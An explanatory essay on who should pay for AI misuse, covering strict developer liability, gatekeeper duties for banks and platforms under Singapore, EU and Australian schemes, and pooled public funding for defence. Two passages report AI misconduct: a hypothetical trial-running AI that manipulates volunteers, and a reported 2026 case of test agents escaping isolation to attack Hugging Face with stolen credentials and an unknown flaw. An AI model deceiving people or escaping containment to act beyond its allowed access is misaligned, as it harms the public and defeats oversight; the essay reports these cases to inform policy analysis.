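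California's AI Transparency Act, which the legislature passed in 2024 and later postponed to August 2026, covers companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users. They must offer a free tool that detects content made by their own systems. The developer pays in advance, and no victim has to sue or prove what caused the harm. But each tool recognises only its own maker's output, so a thief can avoid detection by using a smaller company's program or one on his own computer. The father would also have had to record the call and upload it while the caller was pressing him for money.

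### Weil's proposal

Weil wants courts to treat the development of the most advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law applies this term to uncommon activities that can do great harm even when people carry them out carefully. If a tiger bites a neighbour, its owner is liable, however good the fence was. Weil argues that training and deploying powerful systems that their makers do not understand belongs in the same class, so developers would owe compensation for all the foreseeable harm that comes from the danger.

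Like the bank that had to refund every victim, a developer under strict liability would have to find the best precautions for itself. Sometimes the best precaution is to withhold the system. In 2024 Anthropic proposed to California lawmakers that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and that shortfall contributed to the catastrophe. Weil objected that safety is an unsolved technical problem, so the best known practice may be inadequate, and a developer that followed it could release a dangerous system without fear of liability.

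The comparison with tigers suits some parts of AI better than others. Developing the most advanced models is still uncommon because few companies can train them, but anyone with a laptop can clone a voice. Courts have usually not applied strict liability to everyday activities such as driving. The spread of a capability therefore weakens the legal argument for strict liability while adding to the number of victims.

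The four rules treat the running cases very differently:

| Rule | What the victim must show | The father's $8,000 | A hacked company's ransom and lost business |
|---|---|---|---|
| American negligence | Duty, breach, causation and loss | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| American product liability, in most states | A defect that caused physical harm | No | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect that caused a listed kind of damage | No | No |
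| Strict liability as Weil proposes it | Foreseeable harm from the danger of the system | Yes | Yes |

The other half of the proposal deals with harms too large for anyone to pay for. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its maker and exhaust any insurance. A worse disaster would cost the company nothing extra, so ordinary liability gives it no added reason to prevent one. After the very worst disasters, there may be no court left to sue in. Weil therefore proposes collecting earlier, through punitive damages in cases where a system did modest harm but could easily have done far more.

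Weil gives the example of an AI system running a drug trial that cannot find enough volunteers. Instead of reporting this, the system manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted it to deceive anyone. A system that behaves like this might have waited for a bigger opportunity, so Weil would have the court charge the developer for the injuries and for the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen.

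Let H be the harm a catastrophe would do, and M the most that a developer and its insurers could pay. If near misses happen N times as often as catastrophes, a court can make the developer's expected payments equal the expected harm by adding H/N to the damages for each near miss. But the court cannot collect more than M each time, so this works only if H is at most N × M.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. Suppose also that a court can collect at most $10 billion from the developer. If there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe, a near miss happens about every ten years, the court charges $10 billion for it, and the developer expects to pay $1 billion a year. If there are only ten near misses per catastrophe, the court would need to charge $100 billion for each but could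 collect only $10 billion, so the developer would expect to pay $100 million a year, a tenth of the expected harm. Weil accepts this limit. If near misses turn out to be rare, he thinks governments may need a regulator that approves AI systems before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

A developer might also prevent the near misses and leave the larger danger alone. Weil conceded in an online discussion of his proposal that developers would have this incentive. He would therefore allow punitive damages only where the most cost-effective way of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large one. According to the announcement of a talk he gave in February 2026, hosted by Harvard Law School, he would also require companies to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that they can't count on bankruptcy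 to avoid paying damages.

Other scholars who favour liability give it a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it as a way to fill the gap until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) rejects this view in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer law review article, he writes that other lawyers hardly dispute his account of present law but that his remedies are much more controversial.

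Weil is mostly concerned with disasters, while voice fraud consists of many losses of a few thousand dollars. For such fraud, punitive damages would add little to what strict liability achieves alone. The whole scheme suits hacking better, because a break-in that only steals a water company's customer records may have come close to shutting off the water.

### When the developer's own agents do the harm

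A lawsuit against OpenAI could let courts make a developer pay without first deciding who is responsible for a criminal customer's actions. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The agents were supposed to be in an isolated test environment. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported OpenAI's account that its AI had used stolen credentials and found a previously unknown flaw.

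California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The office also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

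The state says OpenAI broke state law against unfair business practices by misleading people about its safety measures. It also relies on public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets governments act against conduct that endangers the public. The state wants a judge to order changes, impose penalties and make OpenAI give up profits from the risky practices. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

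In its complaint, the state argues that governments, businesses and members of the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Bonta's office put a version of this argument at the top of its press release, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

OpenAI would find it harder to defend itself here than if a customer had hacked Hugging Face, because no criminal made an independent choice that could break the chain of causation. OpenAI ran the test, chose the safeguards and could stop the agents. Despite his doubts about liability, Ball had described a nearly identical case more than a year earlier. He wrote that if an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and began defrauding people, few would dispute that the company could and probably should face liability.

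Florida's earlier suit against OpenAI is different, at least in part. It includes claims for negligence and strict liability, and the state cites the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to the ABA Journal. OpenAI can answer that a person chose to commit that crime.

A win for California would do little to settle who pays when fraudsters use a program that anyone can download. OpenAI still controlled the models in the July attack, and the state's principle about the cost of protection concerns unsafe experiments. A court could accept that principle in full without making any developer pay for a stranger's misuse.

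### Makers of general tools

The main defence against charging developers for strangers' misuse is that nobody charges the makers of other general tools for it. Google's representative compared AI developers to computer makers. Ball's comparison to telephone and electricity companies explains more. If someone defrauds thousands of people by telephone, the victims have no claim against the telephone company. A power company may owe damages if it neglects a line and starts a fire, but nobody would think of suing it over a customer's misuse of electricity. Ball argues that these services support so much of life that charging their providers for misuse would come close to charging them for the harms of civilisation. He also doubts that a court could find any misuse of AI that its maker could not have foreseen, since almost anything people do involves intelligence.

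Ball notes that many of the industries that enjoy this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, so the analogy only supports replacing liability with regulation, not going without both. Under his own proposal, developers could volunteer for oversight by government-licensed private bodies, and in return would not be liable in tort when customers misused their models.

The analogy with electricity also fits badly where a developer runs the model on its own servers and can refuse requests. Weil similarly distinguishes AI from guns, whose makers have been immune since 2005 from most lawsuits over crimes committed with them. He writes that nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI companies are already working to separate good uses from bad. But anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so open-weight models are more like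 guns than Weil suggests.

The Cato Institute applied Calabresi's principle in criticising a Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable when users broke securities law. It argued that a brokerage with a compliance department can avoid violations more cheaply than the maker of a general model, and that even a private investor could ask a lawyer about one trade for less than the developer would spend guarding against every possible violation. This is persuasive for users who want to obey the law. Someone who clones voices to commit fraud does not, so in that case the relevant comparison is between the developer and other lawful parties, such as the bank.

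*A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), proposes that courts presume users are liable for what they prompt a system to produce. The firm has a financial interest in the question. Victims could overcome the presumption where the developer was clearly at fault, for example because it designed a product for wrongdoing. When a stranger uses a cloned voice to steal, this rule would usually leave the victim with a good claim against someone who has disappeared.

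A better argument against charging developers is that it may make them too cautious. A developer that must pay for every misuse may refuse whole categories of request or accept only structured prompts, which leaves the honest majority with a worse tool. This is Coase's point that preventing a harm causes harm of its own. The argument counts against any rule that charges developers for misuse without letting them gain from good uses.

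### Slow courts, small firms and free releases

Ball objects to courts on practical grounds. Very few tort cases reach trial, so courts produce few precedents to guide later developers. Juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. About half of the money goes to lawyers and administration, whereas the American fund that compensates people injured by vaccines delivers an estimated 85% to victims. By the 1980s, uncertainty about liability had left makers of vaccines and sports equipment, and even day-care providers, struggling to afford insurance or get it at all.

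Weil agrees with part of this, since he does not trust regulators to write good safety rules for AI either. Strict liability would make trials simpler by removing the argument over reasonable care. His punitive damages would make them harder, because the court would have to estimate the chance and size of a disaster that never occurred. He admits that the methods for this do not yet exist and wants technical researchers to develop them. Ball raises a separate doubt, that managers tend to ignore a cost that is enormous but remote (Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*). If so, even a perfectly calculated charge would influence them less than its size suggests.

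Opponents also expect liability to favour large companies, which can survive years of litigation, while a start-up often has no lawyer on staff. The venture capital firm a16z warns of a "liability cartel" in which only wealthy firms remain, and asks for caps on damages and for each defendant to pay only for its own share of the fault. Because a16z profits from start-ups, its estimate of the danger should be discounted somewhat, but large companies do have this advantage. The Cato Institute goes further, citing the economist Tyler Cowen's view that full liability for everything their systems produce would probably bankrupt AI providers.

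Weil replies that liability slows a developer only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, which is when society should want it to slow down. If the benefits are larger, customers will pay prices that cover the damages. This argument works for a company that sells access to its model, but not for one that gives the weights away, which would pay for all of the harm and collect only a little of the benefit.

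In the worked example, release brings the developer $20 million a year and others $50 million, at a cost of $43 million. A developer that had to pay that cost would lose $23 million a year, so it would keep the software closed. In theory, Pigou's bounty would solve this problem. If the government paid the developer for the $50 million of benefit to others and charged it for the harm, the developer would release the software and keep the remaining $27 million. But if others gained only $10 million, release would do more harm than good, and liability would rightly prevent it. a16z is therefore correct that liability deters open release, but whether that is a loss depends on how much good the release does, which nobody has measured for voice cloning.

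### What a bill can change after release

These arguments are strongest when the developer can still decide against release. Once copies are out, a fixed fine gives the developer no reason to do anything about them.

A continuing charge could do more. Suppose the law made the developer in the example pay for every fraud loss its published software caused from now on. The developer's own safeguards would barely help, but it could pay the platform $12 million to filter messages and the bank $16 million to check payments. That would cut its yearly bill from $100 million to $58 million, the lowest possible total. One liable developer might arrange this more easily than a hundred banks, because it would get all the savings from the filter and could not wait for someone else to buy it.

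This arrangement could easily fail, however. The platform and the bank would know how much the developer stood to save and could ask for much more than their costs. If the developer had to cover customers' losses, the bank would have no reason to run the checks unless somebody paid it. If five developers had published similar programs, each would prefer that the others pay for the filter. The scheme also assumes that a court can tell whose program made each fraudulent call and that the developer has enough money to pay, and both assumptions are doubtful.

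The surest effect of charging a developer for a past release is on later releases. Other developers will see that they could be charged too, and may withhold the next harmful capability or build in safeguards while safeguards still work. But they need a predictable rule, and a single surprising judgment years after the event gives them only a vague idea of what they will owe.

The effect is also limited to developers the law can reach. Weil concedes that developers might move to countries with weaker rules, and that a foreign company with few assets where the victims live may not pay. If an American developer holds back a model and a Chinese developer publishes an equivalent one 93 days later, which was Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag in December 2026, the restraint delays the capability's release by about three months. In the example, that delay saves about $11 million of the $43 million that the release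 costs each year.

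## The case for charging platforms, banks and other intermediaries

A fraudster who switches from an American voice-cloning program to a Chinese one, or to a copy on his own computer, still needs a telephone company or social network to reach his victim and usually a bank account to collect the money. A bank that holds large payments to new payees will hold the payment to him whichever model made the voice. Its checks therefore remain useful after a capability has spread, when the developer's safeguards have lost most of their value. They also stop frauds that involve no AI, such as those by a talented human mimic, so the reduction in AI misuse does not have to justify their whole cost.

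Intermediaries can already stop many scams. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government steps up industry protections to stop scams* (2026) reports that Australian telephone companies blocked about 110 million scam calls in the last three months of 2025. But firms do not always act on fraud they could detect. The Consumer Action Law Centre's *Joint Consumer Submission* (2026), written with eleven other Australian organisations, describes a couple in their eighties who let scammers into their computer after a fake Microsoft warning. The scammers took about A$100,000 in more than 100 transactions over 48 hours, and the couple's bank intervened only when a receiving bank alerted it. The couple got back A$11.20. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, decided in the bank's favour. The groups chose this case to support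 their argument, but it is a fair example of a bank that could have detected a theft and did not have to pay for missing it.

### Who makes a good gatekeeper

The law professor Reinier Kraakman set out the theory behind such charges in *Gatekeepers* (1986). A gatekeeper is a private party who can prevent a wrong by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer, as a pharmacist does by refusing to sell a drug without a prescription. Kraakman thought that making gatekeepers liable was likely to work only under four conditions:

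- Ordinary penalties cannot deter serious misconduct.
- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it.
- They can stop it reliably, whatever other routes the market offers the wrongdoer.
- A legal rule can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Voice-cloning fraud meets these conditions fairly well. The thief is often abroad and unidentified, so the threat of prison does little to deter him. An American bank usually loses nothing when a thief tricks a customer into paying, and it already holds records that would show many of these payments to be fraudulent. The weak point is that the thief can ask for cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency instead, although a frightened victim may find these slower and stranger than a bank transfer.

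Kraakman also distinguished bouncers, who keep wrongdoers out, from chaperones, who watch over a continuing relationship. Banks have to be both. The student who rented out his account in the voice fraud had genuine papers, so a check when he opened the account would have found nothing wrong, and only a bank that kept watching the account could catch him.

Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner applied similar reasoning to hacking in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2006). American law was moving towards complete immunity for internet providers, which they thought was hard to defend. People who write malicious programs are difficult to find and rarely able to pay for the damage. Their internet providers control the gateway through which the programs spread, and can help to identify who released them. Liability would also make providers take into account the harm that their subscribers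 do to strangers.

Their argument suited the computer worms of the time better than it suits AI-assisted hacking. A worm copies itself to every machine it can find, and a provider can notice a home computer that suddenly contacts thousands of others. An attacker with a good model may need only a few hundred encrypted requests to one company's server, which look to a provider like ordinary traffic. A firm that rents out servers, or an AI service that runs on its maker's machines, can see more of what the attacker is doing. But the attacker can rent elsewhere or run an open-weight model himself, so Kraakman's condition about other routes fails. The best gatekeeper may be the exchange that converts a cryptocurrency ransom into ordinary money.

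### Singapore's order of payment

Governments have begun to apply this theory. To compare their schemes, suppose a customer named Ana loses 10,000 units of her country's currency.

IMDA, Singapore's media and telecoms regulator, proposed dividing some losses among financial institutions, telephone companies and consumers in its *Public consultation on Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* (2023). The framework, which IMDA runs with the country's central bank, took effect in December 2024. Banks must alert customers to outgoing payments in real time, delay risky transactions for 12 hours after someone activates a new security token, and let customers freeze their own accounts at any hour. Telephone companies must block text messages that contain known phishing links or come from unauthorised senders.

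Ana receives a text that appears to come from her bank. She follows the link and types her login details into a copy of the bank's website, and a thief uses them to take 10,000 from her account. If her bank missed one of its duties, it pays her the full 10,000. If the bank met all its duties but the telephone company missed one, the telephone company pays. If both met all their duties, Ana bears the loss.

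This is close to the rule in the worked example under which each firm does its own task or pays the whole loss, except that a telephone company that failed pays nothing if the bank failed too. In theory the exception doesn't matter, because the bank pays for its own failures whatever the telephone company does. The bank therefore has every reason to comply, and once it does, the telephone company pays the whole loss when it fails. But if banks in practice failed in 30% of cases, telephone companies would pay nothing for about 30% of their own failures.

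The framework does not cover payments that victims make themselves, so it would not help the father in the voice fraud. It also places no duties on social networks.

### The European Union's refunds and recourse

The European Union has chosen to make the customer's bank refund losses from certain frauds and then let the bank recover some of the money from other parties. The final compromise is in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually known as the Payment Services Regulation.

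If a thief uses Ana's stolen login details, her bank must refund her, but it may make her bear up to €50 of the loss. If a caller who appears to be using her bank's own number persuades her to transfer the 10,000 herself, the bank must refund all of it, provided she promptly tells the bank and the police. The bank has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal. It can refuse if it has good reason to suspect that she committed fraud or was grossly negligent, but the burden of proof is on the bank. Leaving login details in plain view beside a bank card, for example, counts as gross negligence.

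The impersonation rule does not cover a caller who poses as a relative (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Britain's refund rule would cover most such victims. The agreed EU text still gives the father three other ways to recover his money. His bank must refund him if it cannot show that both banks monitored the payment. He also bears no loss if his bank let the payment go despite objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud, or if the receiving bank released the money despite "clear and incontrovertible" reasons for suspicion. An unusual payment is not a sufficient reason by itself, so the father would probably need something more, such as an earlier report that thieves were using the student's account.

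It also matters who holds the money during a dispute. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Payment services* (2026) concerns a Polish customer who lost about €700 after entering her details on a fake website. Her bank refused a refund, saying she had been grossly negligent. In October 2026 the court ruled that under present law the bank must refund first, normally by the end of the next business day, and may then claim the money back if it proves gross negligence. The new regulation partly reverses this by letting a bank keep the money while it investigates, if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence. Some customers may then give up on money that the bank would otherwise have had to sue to recover.

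Recourse is the right of a party that has paid a victim to recover the money from another party at fault. Under the regulation, Ana's bank can recover the refund from the receiving bank if that bank's failure made the refund necessary. Sources differ on which online firms Ana's bank can also pursue. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* describes a duty on online platforms that know of fraudulent content and fail to remove it. Freshfields' *PSD3/PSR* (2026), a law firm's summary, refers instead to hosting providers that store illegal content, and adds that negotiators dropped broader liability for technology firms.

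The text supports Freshfields' account of who is covered and the Parliament's account of when they must pay. A hosting provider is any firm that stores content for its users, including social networks and companies that rent out web space. It must compensate the bank only if it knew about the illegal content, or knew facts that made it apparent, and did not act promptly to remove it. This recourse covers refunds for unauthorised payments and for bank impersonation. If the father's bank had to refund him because it skipped its monitoring, it could not recover the money from a social network. Telephone companies must take measures against faked caller numbers, but this recourse does not apply to them.

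Suppose thieves use a fake copy of a bank's website to steal 10,000 from each of twelve customers. After the fifth theft, the bank reports the site to the company hosting it, as the regulation requires, but the company leaves it up for two more weeks. The bank refunds all 120,000 and can recover 70,000 from the host for the seven later thefts. The bank bears the other 50,000 unless it can show that the host already knew about the site. The host therefore has a strong reason to remove reported sites quickly and much less reason to look for others.

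The regulation is not yet law. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the EU's governments adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October. A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. The refund rules apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so banks will not owe these refunds before autumn 2028.

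### Australia's three industries

From 31 March 2027, Australia's Scams Prevention Framework requires banks, telephone companies and large digital platforms to take action to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. The draft rules in the Australian Treasury's *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* (2026) would cover a platform only if it has at least 200,000 monthly users in Australia and belongs to a group with global revenue of more than $1 billion.

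Ana would first complain to the firms involved, each of which must give her a statement of how it complied. She could then go to AFCA. If a social network ran a fraudulent advertisement without checking the advertiser, and her bank ignored signs of fraud when she paid, both could owe her money. Mallesons' *Countdown to the SPF* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the government has proposed rules for dividing liability in such cases.

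If the shares were equal, each firm would owe 5,000. Unlike in the worked example's equal split, a firm that did its task would owe nothing. With the figures from that example, a platform that skipped its $12 million filter would owe $50 million whatever the bank did. That would be half of a $100 million loss if the bank also failed, or all of a $50 million loss if the bank did its part.

It is hard to decide who did their part. The Consumer Action Law Centre and its partners object that the draft duties rely on terms such as "reasonable steps", which courts may take years to define, and that victims may have to piece together evidence from several companies. AFCA's past decisions have depended heavily on the details of each case. In April 2026, Mallesons reports, it ordered Bendigo and Adelaide Bank to refund A$475,000 to customers who had brought in a payment instruction with one bank's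 logo and another bank's account number. AFCA ordered the refund even though this scam was harder to spot than 100 withdrawals in two days.

The government wants verified losses below A$3,000 refunded automatically to avoid such disputes. Mallesons gives the median reported loss in 2025 as A$400, so the refund would cover most reported scams, though probably only a small part of the money lost. Ana's 10,000 would not qualify, and somebody who lost A$3,100 would have to argue for compensation that somebody who lost A$2,900 would get automatically. The consumer groups want a limit of at least A$10,000. The Treasury has asked whether firms should be able to deduct a customer contribution from the refund, as insurers do. Mallesons expected the final rules in the second half of 2026.

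### Faked intimate images

AI programs can also turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude image. Much of the harm comes from publishing the image, so the site that hosts it can limit the harm by blocking or removing it, whichever model made it. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Since May 2026, covered platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can penalise platforms that don't comply.

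An EU ban on "nudification" apps works earlier in the chain. The ban, an amendment to the AI Act that has applied since 2 December 2026, also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The app maker is often a small business selling easy access to an image model that anyone can download. Banning the app cannot withdraw the model, but it removes the easiest way for people without technical skill to use it.

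Neither law makes these firms compensate the victim for her losses. If Ana lost 10,000 in wages and legal fees after a colleague posted a fake nude image of her, the host would pay for a removal system and might owe the government a penalty, but Ana would have to seek her 10,000 from the colleague.

| Scheme | Victims it helps | Who bears the 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Those who enter login details on a fake website | The bank if it failed in a duty, otherwise the telephone company if it did, otherwise the victim |
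| EU payment rules (agreed text) | Those whose login details a thief used, or whom a caller posing as their bank deceived | Usually the bank, which may recover from another bank or a host at fault |
| Australia (from March 2027) | Those whom scammers reached or robbed through a covered firm | The firms that broke their duties, otherwise the victim |
| US Take It Down Act and EU nudification ban | Those in fake intimate images | The victim, unless she can recover from the person responsible |

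### Honest customers

A bank that must refund fraud may block too many honest payments. Suppose it earns $2 on an $8,000 transfer and bears the whole loss if the transfer is fraudulent. It gains by refusing the transfer whenever the chance of fraud exceeds 1 in 4,000. If a refusal would cost an honest customer $100, perhaps because she misses the deadline for a deposit on a flat, refusing is worthwhile overall only when the chance exceeds about 1 in 80. When the chance is between those two figures, the bank would refuse payments that it should let through.

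In practice, customers whose payments fail will complain or change banks, so a refusal costs the bank more than $2. The bank can also call the customer instead of refusing outright, and the EU text requires it to try to do so when a payment looks suspicious. The text also forbids the bank to charge a fee for a refusal. But the contact requirement does not cover instant transfers, which must arrive within ten seconds, so the bank has to accept or refuse them based on its systems' checks.

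Platforms have a similar incentive. The Take It Down Act protects a platform from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith, but a platform that leaves up an unlawful image risks a penalty. The act also gives the person who posted the image no formal right to have it restored, so platforms will usually find it safer to remove an image when a request is doubtful. The Australian draft codes are better in this respect because they require a firm to reverse a block as soon as practicable after finding that what it blocked was not a scam.

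Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. To detect a cloned voice, a telephone company would have to listen to the call, and a messaging service that encrypts its users' messages cannot read them without weakening the encryption for everyone. Other checks intrude much less. A telephone company doesn't need to listen to a call to check whether it really comes from the number on the screen, and a bank can spot a suspicious payment from records it must keep anyway.

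The EU rules mostly favour these less intrusive checks. They limit the data that banks may analyse and share, and bar telephone and messaging companies from indiscriminately monitoring the content of all communications. A bank must assess the information itself before closing a customer's account because another bank has reported a suspicion. Mistakes will still happen, and an innocent person whose name circulates among banks may find it hard to open an account.

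Banks would probably pass much of the cost on to their customers, which critics say makes charging banks pointless. But passing it on spreads the loss, which Calabresi counted as a benefit. A bank that prevents more fraud than its rivals can charge less, so it still has a reason to improve its checks, though that reason is weaker where few banks compete. Small banks may struggle, since a monitoring system that costs $2 million a year works out at 20 cents per customer for a bank with 10 million customers and $20 for a bank with 100,000.

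### Misuse that goes around the gate

An intermediary can stop only the harm that passes through its own service. The Australian consumer groups point out that the framework leaves out dating platforms, online marketplaces, email services and payment firms that are not banks. Their advisers have already seen scammers shift towards payment services such as Revolut and Western Union, and they expect the gaps to attract more fraud. Governments can extend the rules, and the groups suggest basic duties for every digital platform, with stricter ones for the largest. But each extension takes time, and the framework's own duties will begin more than two years after parliament passed it.

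Some misuse needs no intermediary that a government could usefully charge. A teenager can make a fake nude image of a classmate on his own computer and show it to friends on his phone. Neither the app ban nor the removal duty would stop him. The hackers who exploited a ten-year-old flaw in PHP in October 2026 needed only an internet connection and unpatched servers. They did not have to deceive a bank's customer or place an advertisement.

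## The case for public and pooled funding

PHP, the language with the ten-year-old flaw, is open-source software maintained by volunteers and a small foundation. Anyone may use it for free, read its code and suggest changes. When the maintainers repair a flaw, every website that installs the repair is safer, including those whose owners never gave the project money. Economists call software like this a public good because one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and it is impractical to exclude people who did not pay. Each user can hope that someone else will pay, so the users together tend to pay too little.

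Supporters of public or pooled funding think much of the defence against AI misuse protects people whether or not they pay for it, as a police raid on a fraud ring protects people who have never heard of the ring. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, compares the task to the way cities learned to live with fire through hydrants, fire departments and building codes. He does not say how to divide the cost, but hydrants were paid for collectively, not by individual householders.

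### How much one user will pay

Suppose 1,000 firms rely on the same open-source library, which is ready-made code that programmers build into their own products. Attacks through its flaws cost the firms $10 million a year together. The largest firm loses $1 million of that, and each of the others loses about $9,000. A security engineer costs $200,000 a year, and each engineer who works on the library halves the remaining loss.

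No small firm would spend $200,000 on an engineer to save itself $4,500. The largest firm would hire two engineers, because the first would save it $500,000 and the second another $250,000, but a third would save it only $125,000. The other 999 firms would benefit without paying. A third engineer would save all the firms together $1.25 million, though, and a fourth and fifth would also save them more than they cost. Pay and losses would total $2.9 million a year with two engineers and about $1.3 million with five.

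If every firm paid $1,000 a year, the money would cover five engineers, and even the small firms would be nearly $1,000 a year better off. But each firm would do better still by keeping its $1,000 while the others paid, so somebody has to collect the money.

Varian derived this pattern for computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. When reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, even if another could do it more cheaply. If users are identical, adding more raises the ideal amount of effort but not the amount they provide. In the example, another thousand small firms would raise the ideal number of engineers to six, but the largest firm would still hire two.

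### Effort that adds up and effort that does not

Economists had usually assumed that a community's supply of a public good is the sum of what its members contribute. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1983) added two cases, one in which only the smallest contribution counts and one in which only the largest does. Varian illustrates all three with a city's walls. A wall's strength may depend on its builders' total effort. If its height varies, it may protect the city only as well as its lowest point does. If the city has several walls, perhaps only the highest matters.

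Defence against AI-assisted hacking involves all three kinds of problem. Searching code for flaws is roughly a total-effort problem, because more searching finds more flaws. Writing a repair is closer to a best-effort problem, because everyone can use one good repair. Installing repairs across a network is a weakest-link problem, because an attacker may need only one unrepaired machine.

Hirshleifer found that people's contributions fall less far short of the ideal when protection depends on the weakest link than when it depends on the best effort. Someone who skimps on his own link lowers his own protection and cannot expect the others to make up for it. When only the best effort counts, everyone is tempted to wait for the strongest party to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute in turn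 and found the same pattern. They also noted that people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts, so the engineer example probably exaggerates the shortfall.

Weakest links still need help when the parties are unequal. In Varian's model, identical parties choose the ideal level of care without help, but if their costs differ, the party for whom care is most expensive sets the level for the whole system. That party may be a town water company with one part-time technician, and a grant to it could then do more for everyone connected to it than the same grant to a bank. The hackers who used the old PHP flaw found servers whose owners had not installed the repair. Money for finding new flaws would have done little for those owners, but help installing old repairs might have done a lot.

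Varian also modelled a contest between a defender and an attacker, each weighing the cost of effort against what he stands to gain. If effort costs the defender less relative to his stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter him. If it costs the attacker less relative to his stake, the defender has to do everything he can, and the attacks continue anyway. AI that makes break-ins cheap puts more defenders in the second position. Subsidising defenders' tools has the opposite effect, which may be the best economic argument for doing so.

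### Neglect that endangers others

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, studied a related problem in which one party's neglect weakens everyone else's reason to be careful. Their example is two airlines that pass luggage to each other. Screening bags for bombs costs an airline 95. An airline that does not screen has a 10% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in a bag it checked in. An airline whose partner does not screen also faces a 20% chance of losing 1,000 to a bag the partner passes on. An airline can lose the 1,000 only once.

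| | Cost to airline A | Cost to airline B |
|---|---|---|
| Both screen | 95 | 95 |
| Only A screens | 295 | 100 |
| Neither screens | 280 | 280 |

If B screens, A would rather pay 95 to screen than face an expected loss of 100. If B doesn't, screening raises A's expected cost from 280 to 295, so A doesn't screen either. Both airlines can therefore end up not screening, at an expected cost of 280 each, even though each would pay only 95 if both screened.

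A small public subsidy can get both airlines to screen. A subsidy of slightly more than 15 makes screening worthwhile for A whatever B does, and once A screens, B will screen without a subsidy. The total cost, including the subsidy, falls from 560 to 190. Kunreuther and Heal show that a tax can have the same effect. A tax of slightly more than 15 on airlines that do not screen would be enough, and neither airline would pay it once both screened.

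Computer networks are harder to protect than airlines, because a bomb in a bag can destroy only one plane, while a hacker who gets into one machine may reach every other machine on the network. As more machines go unprotected, an owner's benefit from protecting her own shrinks towards zero. A subsidy to one owner then achieves little, so the government has to pay or compel many owners at once. Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that an industry association could refuse to deal with careless firms, as an airline could refuse unscreened transferred bags.

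Some defences make other people less safe. A burglar who sees an alarm sign may rob the house next door. Hidden car trackers protect other people too, because a thief cannot tell which cars have one. Kunreuther and Heal cite research by Ayres and Levitt, who found that owners of the Lojack tracker received less than a tenth of its benefit to society. If a bank's visible checks send fraudsters to another bank, a subsidy for those checks partly pays to move fraud elsewhere. A repair to a shared software library protects every user who installs it, so the same public money should do more good there.

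### Money from taxes

General taxes are a good way to fund a benefit that nearly everyone shares, and they can pay for work that no firm could profit from. But they have usually paid for only part of a defence. For example, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and safety campaigns all helped. Car buyers mostly paid for the equipment, and taxpayers for the police and the campaigns.

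Governments already fund some work to limit this kind of harm. In November 2021 the US Congress provided $1 billion over four years for the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, and required states to pass at least 80% of their grants to local governments and at least 25% to rural areas. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays people to maintain open-source software and spent more than €20 million in its first two years. In 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute offered up to £8.5 million for research into protecting society from AI risks.

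Critics say governments are too slow. American states could first apply for the cybersecurity grants in September 2022, ten months after Congress approved the money, whereas on some measures open-weight models match the best closed ones within three or four months. Supporters reply that much of the work has been waiting for years. A slow programme started at any time in the previous several years could have helped owners repair the PHP flaw before October 2026. A standing fund with staff and rules in place would also respond to a new capability faster than a legislature starting from nothing.

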